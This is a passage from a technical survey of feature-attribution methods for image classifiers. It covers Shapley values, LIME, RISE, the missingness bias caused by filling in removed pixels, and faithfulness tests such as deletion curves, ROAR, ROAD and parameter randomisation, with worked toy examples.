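Negative values mark evidence against the class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the answer while parts of its body counted against it, probably because they were evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf". The maps also depend on whether they explain the scores before the softmax or the probabilities after it. When Zintgraf and colleagues used the scores for a photograph of an elephant, the maps for three kinds of elephant looked alike. When they used the probabilities, in which the classes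 compete, the ears stood out as the feature that separated one kind from the others.

### When two regions carry the same evidence

Removing one region at a time fails when the picture contains the same evidence twice. For example, suppose a hypothetical network gives a photograph of a two-humped camel a score of 12 if at least one hump is visible, 6 if only the head is visible, and 0 if none of these are visible. Covering only the left hump, the right hump or the head leaves at least one hump visible, so the score stays at 12, all three regions get zero credit, and the occlusion map is blank even though the prediction is confident.

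The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, solves this by adding the regions to an empty picture one at a time. Each region's credit is the rise in the score when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. As a formula,

*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · (*u*(*S* with *i*) − *u*(*S*))

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the regions in *S* arrive before *i*.

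Three regions can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Left hump | Right hump | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, head | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, head, right | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left, head | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Right, head, left | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Head, left, right | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Head, right, left | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The credits add up to 12, the difference between the full picture's score and the empty one's. This is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, which game theorists call efficiency. Shapley values also meet the symmetry, zero-credit and linearity requirements, and no other rule that uses only the scores *u*(*S*) meets all four.

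Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most images, because they average over every subset of regions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into blocks of 16 by 16, has 196 regions and therefore 2<sup>196</sup> possible subsets, or about 10<sup>59</sup>. Practical methods estimate the average from a sample of subsets. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

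### LIME and RISE

LIME also samples partly hidden pictures, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and grey out random selections of them. They then look for a simple function *g* that predicts the network's output *f* from the list of superpixels still showing:

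*ξ*(*x*) = argmin<sub>g</sub> Σ<sub>z</sub> *π*<sub>x</sub>(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is a partly hidden picture, and *z*′ records each of its superpixels as 1 if shown and 0 if hidden. The weight *π*<sub>x</sub>(*z*) = exp(−distance²/*σ*²) is larger for pictures closer to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. For images, *g* is a weighted sum that uses at most *K* superpixels, and its weights are the explanation.

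The choice of *π* changes the explanation. In the two-humped example, equal weights for all eight subsets and no penalty give each hump 4.5 and the head 1.5. If only the full picture and the pictures with one region missing count, the fit reproduces occlusion and gives every region zero. Another choice of *π* yields exactly the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, relies on this. None of these fits can fully reproduce the network, because its score isn't a sum of separate contributions from each region. With equal weights, the fitted function predicts 15 for the full picture, where the network gives 12. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reporting how well the function fits. They also note that some rules can't be expressed by scoring superpixels individually, such as one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

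RISE does without superpixels and without a fitted model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture by thousands of random masks and average the masks, weighting each one by the class score it produced:

*S*(pixel) ≈ (1 / (E[*M*] · *N*)) Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*(picture ⊙ *M*<sub>i</sub>) · *M*<sub>i</sub>(pixel)

RISE calculates a pixel's importance as the network's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Switching individual pixels on and off could cause erratic changes in the network's output, so RISE starts with coarse grids of ones and zeros and enlarges them into masks with soft edges. In one example, a network identified a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

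For the camel, RISE gives 12, 12 and 10.5 when each region is kept independently with probability one half. These scores rank the regions in the same order as LIME's, because each is half the region's equal-weight LIME score plus the overall average score of 9.75. RISE does not subtract the average score for masks that hide the region, so a region with no effect would still get 9.75.

| Method | Left hump | Right hump | Head | Sum |
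|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| LIME, equal weights, no penalty | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| RISE, even odds | 12 | 12 | 10.5 | 34.5 |

### A pixel cannot be absent

All of these calculations assume that *u*(*S*) exists, but an ordinary network needs a value for every pixel. Something has to fill the hole, and the credit depends on what. In the original camel network, the score falls by 2 points for every point that the ground reading *g* falls from its value of 4:

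| What replaces the sand | Ground reading | Credit for the sand |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 8 |
| Ground of average brightness (suppose *g* = 2) | 2 | 4 |
| A blurred copy of the sand | about 4 | about 0 |
| New sand painted by an image generator | about 4 | about 0 |

Blurring a desert to measure its importance gives a score near zero, because the blurred desert is still bright and yellow. Covert and colleagues make the same point about mountains and other large, smooth objects, and conclude that blurring doesn't fully remove anything.

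Real networks may respond to a black patch in a less orderly way than the invented one does. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which blocks were black. When a random half of each picture was hidden, the network's answers were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with a quarter hidden, its new answers were mostly unrelated to what was still visible. The black blocks had added evidence for grids and boxes, so a drop in the "flatworm" score was partly due to the pattern they formed.

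This damages the explanations too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filling colours and found that the top-ranked regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. Filling with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture, or random noise at each pixel caused about the same bias as black. Blur caused less, but people could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred pictures. A plain filling can also create a misleading outline. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a canvas of one colour may look like a balloon to the classifier. They consider the problem less severe on a blurred canvas, which has no sharp edges.

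Vision transformers don't need hidden patches to be filled in, because each patch is tagged with its position and the attention layers accept any number of patches. Jain and colleagues left the hidden patches out. Their transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. To check whether incomplete sets of patches were out-of-distribution, they trained new copies of both networks with half the patches missing. The new ResNet-50 behaved very differently from the original when patches were missing, while the new transformer behaved much like the old one. This is fairly good evidence that leaving patches out does not take a transformer's input far out-of-distribution. Retraining also fixed the ResNet's explanations, but they then described the retrained network instead of the one in use.

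*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more images that transformers classify correctly when patches are left out, but that ResNet-50 gets wrong when the same areas are masked. Part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Jain and colleagues' transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even when given black pixels, and leaving the patches out reduced the bias further. But black pixels can still mislead a transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe one that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

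Their remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its scores. If *z* is the list of class scores for a masked picture, they replace it with *Wz* + *b* and choose the matrix *W* and the vector *b* so that the corrected answer matches the network's answer for the whole picture. This is cheap, and the fitting problem has no false optima. They measure success by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift under masking:

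bias = KL(class frequencies with masking ‖ class frequencies without masking)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal. Sridhar and colleagues report large reductions, often comparable to those from retraining.

This target could hide the effect that removal is supposed to reveal, because some of the random masks cover the tumour and the correction is still fitted to bring back the answer "tumour". The measure wouldn't detect this, because it compares only totals. For example, a network that answered at random in the right proportions would have a bias of zero.

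### Plausible fillings and their assumptions

If unnatural fillings cause the trouble, the obvious response is to use natural ones. The ideal would be to average the network's output over everything that could plausibly fill the hole, given what is still visible:

*u*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>]

Covert and colleagues argue that only this definition agrees with the ordinary rules of probability, and they use it to interpret credits as amounts of information. Nobody can compute the average exactly for photographs, so researchers approximate it. Zintgraf and colleagues compared patches taken from the same position in other photographs with patches sampled from a simple statistical model of the surrounding pixels. The sampled patches gave maps that concentrated more on the object. Later methods use image generators to fill in the missing area.

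But a natural filling changes what the method measures, because a pixel now gets credit only if it matters to the network and is also hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues see this as an advantage, since predictable pixels are redundant. But a patch of sand in a desert is easy to predict. Even if the whole desert is removed, a generator trained on similar photographs will probably put sand back under a camel, because it has learned the same association between camels and sand that the explanation was supposed to expose. The network's score would then barely change, and a network that relies heavily on sand would appear to ignore it.

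Filling a hole with values that fit the visible pixels can also credit pixels that the network never uses. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the network uses only the first. The first can be inferred from the second, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. KernelSHAP instead fills the hole with values from random training pictures, regardless of what is still visible. The unused pixel then gets no credit, but the network is run on pictures in which the two pixels differ, which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are guaranteed to give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent of one another, and neighbouring pixels almost never are.

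Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example of a surprising result from the conditional version. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The carbohydrates have no association with diabetes, but they get a negative Shapley value when the patient has eaten a lot, because a large breakfast explains a high glucose reading that would otherwise suggest the disease. Someone reading the Shapley values could conclude that breakfast protects against diabetes.

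Sridhar and colleagues also object, on more practical grounds, that generators and other elaborate ways of filling in removed regions can introduce their own artefacts. A change in score after inpainting may therefore be due to the lost content or the new content.

### Interactions between regions

Even with a perfect filling, one score per region leaves something out. The Shapley values of the two-humped camel are 5, 5 and 2. A network that simply added 5 points for each hump and 2 for the head would have the same Shapley values, but covering one hump would cost it 5 points, while the original network would lose nothing. The difference lies in how the regions combine. For two regions, starting from an empty picture, the interaction is

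*u*({*i*, *j*}) − *u*({*i*}) − *u*({*j*}) + *u*(∅)

For the humps this is 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12, and the negative sign means that they duplicate each other. For the additive network it is zero. A positive value would mean that the regions are worth more together than separately. The Harsanyi dividend extends the idea to larger groups by subtracting from a group's value whatever the smaller groups within it already account for. With many regions there are too many groups to check them all, so in practice one has to choose which to examine.

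*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of individual pixels, whereas earlier methods mostly used larger units, such as superpixels in Archipelago and square patches in MoXI. It starts from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients score and finds others whose mixed second derivative with it, ∂²*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>∂*x*<sub>j</sub>, exceeds a threshold. This derivative measures how much a change in one pixel alters the network's sensitivity to the other. The method adds these pixels to the group and repeats the search from them, using a segmentation program to keep each group within one part of the picture. For ImageNet, it stops at five groups of up to 2,000 pixel values each.

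To test the maps, Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measured the loss of accuracy. Higher scores are better:

| Network (ImageNet) | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets from random starting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
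| DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

H-Sets did best on all four networks, but it took 16 to 46 seconds per picture, compared with a quarter of a second or less for Integrated Gradients. The last column suggests that much of H-Sets' lead over MoXI comes from the starting pixels, which an ordinary single-pixel attribution supplies. In a separate check on a classifier trained on handwritten digits with a small patch that revealed the answer, H-Sets highlighted the patch.

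It is less clear that the maps describe interactions. The search keeps only pairs whose mixed derivative is above a positive threshold. If two pixels each raise the score and duplicate each other, their mixed derivative is negative, so the search would miss redundancy like that of the two humps. The second derivatives also come from a smoothed copy of the network, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero within each piece. Each group's score then sums absolute gradients over random subsets of its pixels, so it includes the pixels' individual contributions and discards the sign. Finally, H-Sets merges the groups into a single heatmap, in which two regions that raise the score only together can look the same as two that could replace each other.

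## Faithfulness and the tests meant to measure it

Kavak and Wachinger ranked attribution methods largely by removing the top-ranked pixels and recording how far the network's output fell, and Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets in a similar way. Indirect tests like these are hard to avoid because nobody knows in advance what the right heatmap for an ordinary photograph is. Each test measures a proxy for faithfulness and needs assumptions to connect the two.

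### Deletion and insertion curves

In the deletion test, the researcher removes pixels from a picture in order of their scores, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The area under the resulting curve is the method's score, and a lower area is better because the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in the paper that introduced RISE. Some researchers also remove the least relevant pixels first. A good ranking should then keep the probability high for as long as possible.

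The invented camel network shows what scores well on these tests. Its score is 10 for the whole photograph and 0 for a black one. The table uses this score instead of a probability, and missing pixels are filled with black.

| Order | Score as parts are removed | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, animal, sky | 10, 2, −2, 0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
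| Animal, sand, sky | 10, 6, −2, 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Sand, sky, animal | 10, 2, 4, 0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The first order comes from the occlusion and Integrated Gradients credits. The second is a guess a person might make without knowing anything about the network. The third follows the size of the gradient, with sand placed ahead of sky to break a tie. The gradient describes this network's sensitivity exactly, yet it does worse than the guess on both tests. Deletion and insertion measure the effects of removal, so a map can be right about sensitivity and still fail them. Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so multiplying the sand's credit by 100 would change the heatmap considerably but leave the areas under both curves the same.

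Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, describe two more weaknesses. A heatmap that highlights far more of the picture than the network needs can score almost the same as a compact one. Deletion also gives a poor score to a map that marks only one of several sufficient regions. In the two-humped camel, either hump is enough for the full score of 12. But a map that ranks the left hump first and the right hump last has a worse deletion area (10) than one that ranks both humps ahead of the head (8).

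An alternative score is higher when the highlighted pixels alone give accurate predictions and the remaining pixels don't, minus the fraction of the image that the map highlights. This favours compact maps, but it gives one percentage point of image area the same weight as one point of the accuracy-based score, and nothing about the network determines that weighting.

### The filling can hide the difference from chance

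The values that replace removed pixels can ruin a test as well as an explanation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They ranked the patches of each test scan with several attribution methods, removed them in steps of 5%, and repeated the deletion test with four kinds of removal. The first two replaced patches with "black" or "white", set ten standard deviations below and above the average intensity, outside the range of any test scan. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer's attention layers, so nothing has to replace them.

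| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM clearly outperforms random order with attention masking, but not with black filling. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and random order 0.512 (lower is better), and their 95% confidence intervals are far apart. With black filling, the scores are 0.347 and 0.355, and the intervals overlap.

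Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the two columns. Nearly all of the difference comes from random order, which looks much worse once the removed patches stop disturbing the network, probably because black patches destroyed the prediction almost immediately, wherever they fell. Every score in the black column is close to one third, the average class probability for a three-class network that ignores its input.

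Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings of methods depend strongly on the filling, but their results support a narrower claim for the best methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four fillings, and the gaps between them were well within the error margins. The choice of filling mostly affected whether the test could tell a good deletion order from a random one. A deletion score is therefore very hard to interpret without the score for random order under the same filling.

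Poolpol and colleagues also found that much of the best methods' lead came from producing maps specific to the class being explained. Attention rollout produces one map for all classes, so they made comparable versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order. Gradient Attention Rollout's score rose to 0.409, about the same as plain attention rollout's 0.413.

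These results come from one network and 116 test scans, and the network was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly point out that a map should be faithful to a weak model too. But when a network's confidence is often low, it has less room to fall, which probably makes differences between methods harder to detect.

### Remove and retrain

Attention masking is available only for transformers. An older remedy is to train on the altered pictures so that they are familiar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a map for every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If the ranking is good, the new networks should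 be much less accurate.

Removing pixels at random showed why retraining might matter. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. With a random 90% of pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held enough information for classification, and the original network failed mostly because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

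Three attribution methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking of pixels on three collections of photographs, and no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, keeping only the top-ranked pixels, and found that it barely distinguished between the methods. DiffROAR, a later variant, compares the results of keeping the top-ranked pixels with those of keeping the bottom-ranked ones.

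ROAR is now mainly of historical interest as a ranking of methods, partly because it takes so much computation and partly because retraining changes what is being measured. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the retrained networks indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas the explanation was about one particular network. Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't drop, either the original network didn't use the pixels or the image contains the same information elsewhere. They remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden drop can reveal when the last copy of that information is removed.

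ROAR can give a faithful map a bad score when a network relies on a shortcut. Suppose the original network recognises camels only by the sand. A faithful map ranks the sand first, so ROAR removes the sand from every picture, and new networks trained on the edited pictures learn to recognise the animal. Their accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map scores badly. A map that highlighted both the animal and the sand would score better, although the original network never used the animal.

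Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other twelve first. The original linear model quickly became less accurate, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. The original model did depend on the other twelve, because all 16 features shared a common source of noise and a least-squares model generally uses the twelve to cancel that noise in the four, much as the camel network uses the sky. Hooker and colleagues instead took the early loss of accuracy as an artefact of not retraining.

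The smoothness of a map also affects its ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, scored much better. Smoothing the maps of a third method, InputIBA, raised its score to about Grad-CAM's level. A new network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't do this for a solid missing patch. Blurring a map can therefore raise its score without making it more faithful.

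### Leakage through the shape of the hole, and ROAD

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn to use the holes left by the removed pixels as clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, but removing those pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained network still answers correctly and the map looks useless.

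The shapes of the holes can reveal a picture's class. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on the masks, which are black-and-white pictures showing where pixels were removed, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. A network trained on the full photographs reached 85%. This may also help explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask is unrelated to the picture and cannot leak its class.

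Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the quantity they want to measure. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the picture after filling, then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, the information in the picture once the mask is known, is the one we want to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last is what the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the filled picture. If the filling is a single recognisable colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and all of the mask's information counts towards the result.

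The remedy is to fill in the missing pixels so that their removal is hard to detect. Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. When some of those neighbours are missing too, the method solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels together.

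This made the tests agree much better. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight methods from removing the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the least relevant first. The new filling raised this to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". It takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time and tests the original network rather than a retrained one, which removes *GANMEX*'s objection.

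The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad came first, followed by the plain method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In the ROAR tests on larger photographs, the last two had ranked highest and SmoothGrad lowest. Leakage can't account for the whole reversal, because the plain method already came first on CIFAR-10 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour. But it would be unwise to keep citing the ROAR ranking as a general result.

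Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests may share an error. ROAD fills removed pixels with averages of their neighbours, which restores whatever can be predicted from those neighbours. Like filling the gaps with an image generator, this can hide a network's reliance on a feature such as sand. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) nonetheless applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers, because standard deletion and insertion can leak information through the holes. It also counts overlap with the object as evidence that its method is faithful, although this overlap measures plausibility.

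### Randomising the network's parameters

Another approach is to change the network instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map stays the same after the network loses everything it learned, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised single layers and, separately, compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

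Randomising the network substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values. The maps still looked like the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and their absolute values remained correlated with those of the original maps. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

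The signs had already caused a dispute over an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, examined its results for handwritten digits. About 80% of the pixels in such a picture are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero credit whatever the network, so any two maps agree on most pixels. Counting only the other pixels reduced the correlation of absolute values from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is also what multiplying the picture by random numbers produces. Sundararajan and Taly say this doesn't show that the maps are trustworthy.

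A correct method can fail a test that compares its maps for a trained network and a random one. A handwritten digit, for example, is usually the only thing in its picture, so both networks may respond to it, and the maps would then be similar. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks where the two networks should differ. In one, each picture contained an object that determined the label and another that didn't, such as a cup of espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the right object for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation has to depend on the network, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate the available methods.

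The amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods too, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common measure of similarity between two maps *A* and *B* is the structural similarity index, which compares them patch by patch and contains the factor

(2*σ*<sub>AB</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>)

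where *σ*<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two patches, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, which brings the factor close to zero, the best possible result in this test. Noisy gradient maps therefore have an advantage over clean ones that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, class scores can stay correlated with their original values after a layer is randomised. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat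 plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of their ranking in randomisation tests.

Researchers have since repaired parts of the procedure. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise in the maps and another that measures how much more complex the maps become after randomisation, without comparing them with each other. Both versions still have the test's basic limit, which is that a map can depend on a network's weights without explaining the network. For example, a program that used the weights as the seed for random pixels would produce a completely different map for every network.

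### What complete and linear credits cannot reveal

All these tests examine particular maps. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) instead ask what anyone could infer from a perfectly calculated map. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own.

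Suppose a network's only input is the brightness *v* of the ground, which is 3 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the credit assigned to *v* to equal the score at 3 minus the score at 0.

| Score of the network | Credit for the ground | Effect of slightly brighter ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2*v* | 6 | score rises |
| 2.8*v* up to *v* = 2.5, then 12 − 2*v* | 6 | score falls |
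| 2.4*v* up to *v* = 2.5, then 6 | 6 | none |
| 6 for every *v* | 0 | none |

When the credit is 6, the score can rise, fall or stay constant near the photograph. The last two networks behave identically there but have different credits. Linearity extends the example to pictures with many pixels, because adding pixels that the network ignores does not change the credit for the ground.

The general result concerns someone who looks at the credits and has to decide between two descriptions of how the score responds near the picture, for instance "it changes with this pixel" and "it doesn't". Specificity is the worst-case chance of being right when the first description they consider is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any rule based on the credits,

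specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than ignoring the credits and flipping a coin. The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline has to include values outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image usually does. The set of possible networks also has to be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the picture and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition.

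The theorem describes the worst case. Training might tend to produce networks whose credits are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the credits predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, but people usually read heatmaps for whole regions. Although the theorem extends to groups of features, the experiments didn't measure how often conclusions about regions are wrong in practice.

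Some questions escape the theorem. If the network is linear, the credits identify its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably detects whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, one can skip the map and query the network directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, Bilodeau and colleagues try *n* random values for it and look for a change in the output. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

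1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*L**δ*))<sup>n</sup>

where *δ* is the size of the allowed change in the pixel, *ε* the smallest effect of interest, and *L* a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 5% and *ε* = 1%, five queries give a detection rate of 92% for one pixel. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 queries. The same arithmetic gives about 200 million for twenty pixels, so this works for a small watermark but not for an arbitrary region of a photograph.

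Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what people can learn from its attributions. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that summary. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate each other. Roughly, two equally good networks may rely on different copies of the same information, so a faithful ranking has to change when one network replaces the other.

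### What a good score supports

A good deletion score supports the claim that removing pixels in the map's order changes the network's output sooner than removing them at random, given a particular way of filling in the removed pixels. A good insertion score supports the corresponding claim about restoring pixels. This is closer to showing that those pixels are sufficient for the output, although the partly restored images may not resemble any photograph. Neither test justifies treating the map's value for a pixel as a measure of how much that pixel contributes.

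A good ROAR result shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that new networks couldn't recover from the rest of the picture or from the shape of the holes. This helps in deciding which parts of an image to collect or store. Claiming that the original network used those pixels requires a test on that network. ROAD tests the original network, but only for its use of content that a pixel's neighbours don't already predict.

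Passing the parameter randomisation test means only that the map depends on what the network learned. A failure is a good reason to look more closely, provided that the randomised network behaves differently from the trained one and the comparison keeps the signs of the credits. For complete and linear methods, the axioms guarantee that the credits add up to a known difference in score. Removing a watermark from a hospital's X-ray images and running the network again would show how the removal affects its output.

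## Distractors, suppressors and the dispute over what counts as important

In the invented camel network, the sky carries no information about which animal is in the picture. Gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients still assign it importance, because the network subtracts the sky reading from the ground reading. Haufe and colleagues consider such scores misleading, while many other researchers think they accurately describe the network.

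### Distractors, suppressors and spurious features

Let *Y* be the label and *X* one feature of the input. *X* is a distractor if knowing it alone doesn't change the probability of any label:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*)

A suppressor is a distractor that becomes informative next to other features, so a model predicts better with it than without it:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*), but P(*Y* | *X*, other features) ≠ P(*Y* | other features)

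A spurious feature, by contrast, does carry information about the label in the training data.

| Kind of feature | Informative alone, in the training data | Helps next to other features | In camel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distractor | no | no | dust on the lens |
| Suppressor | no | yes | brightness of the sky |
| Spurious feature | yes | usually | sand |

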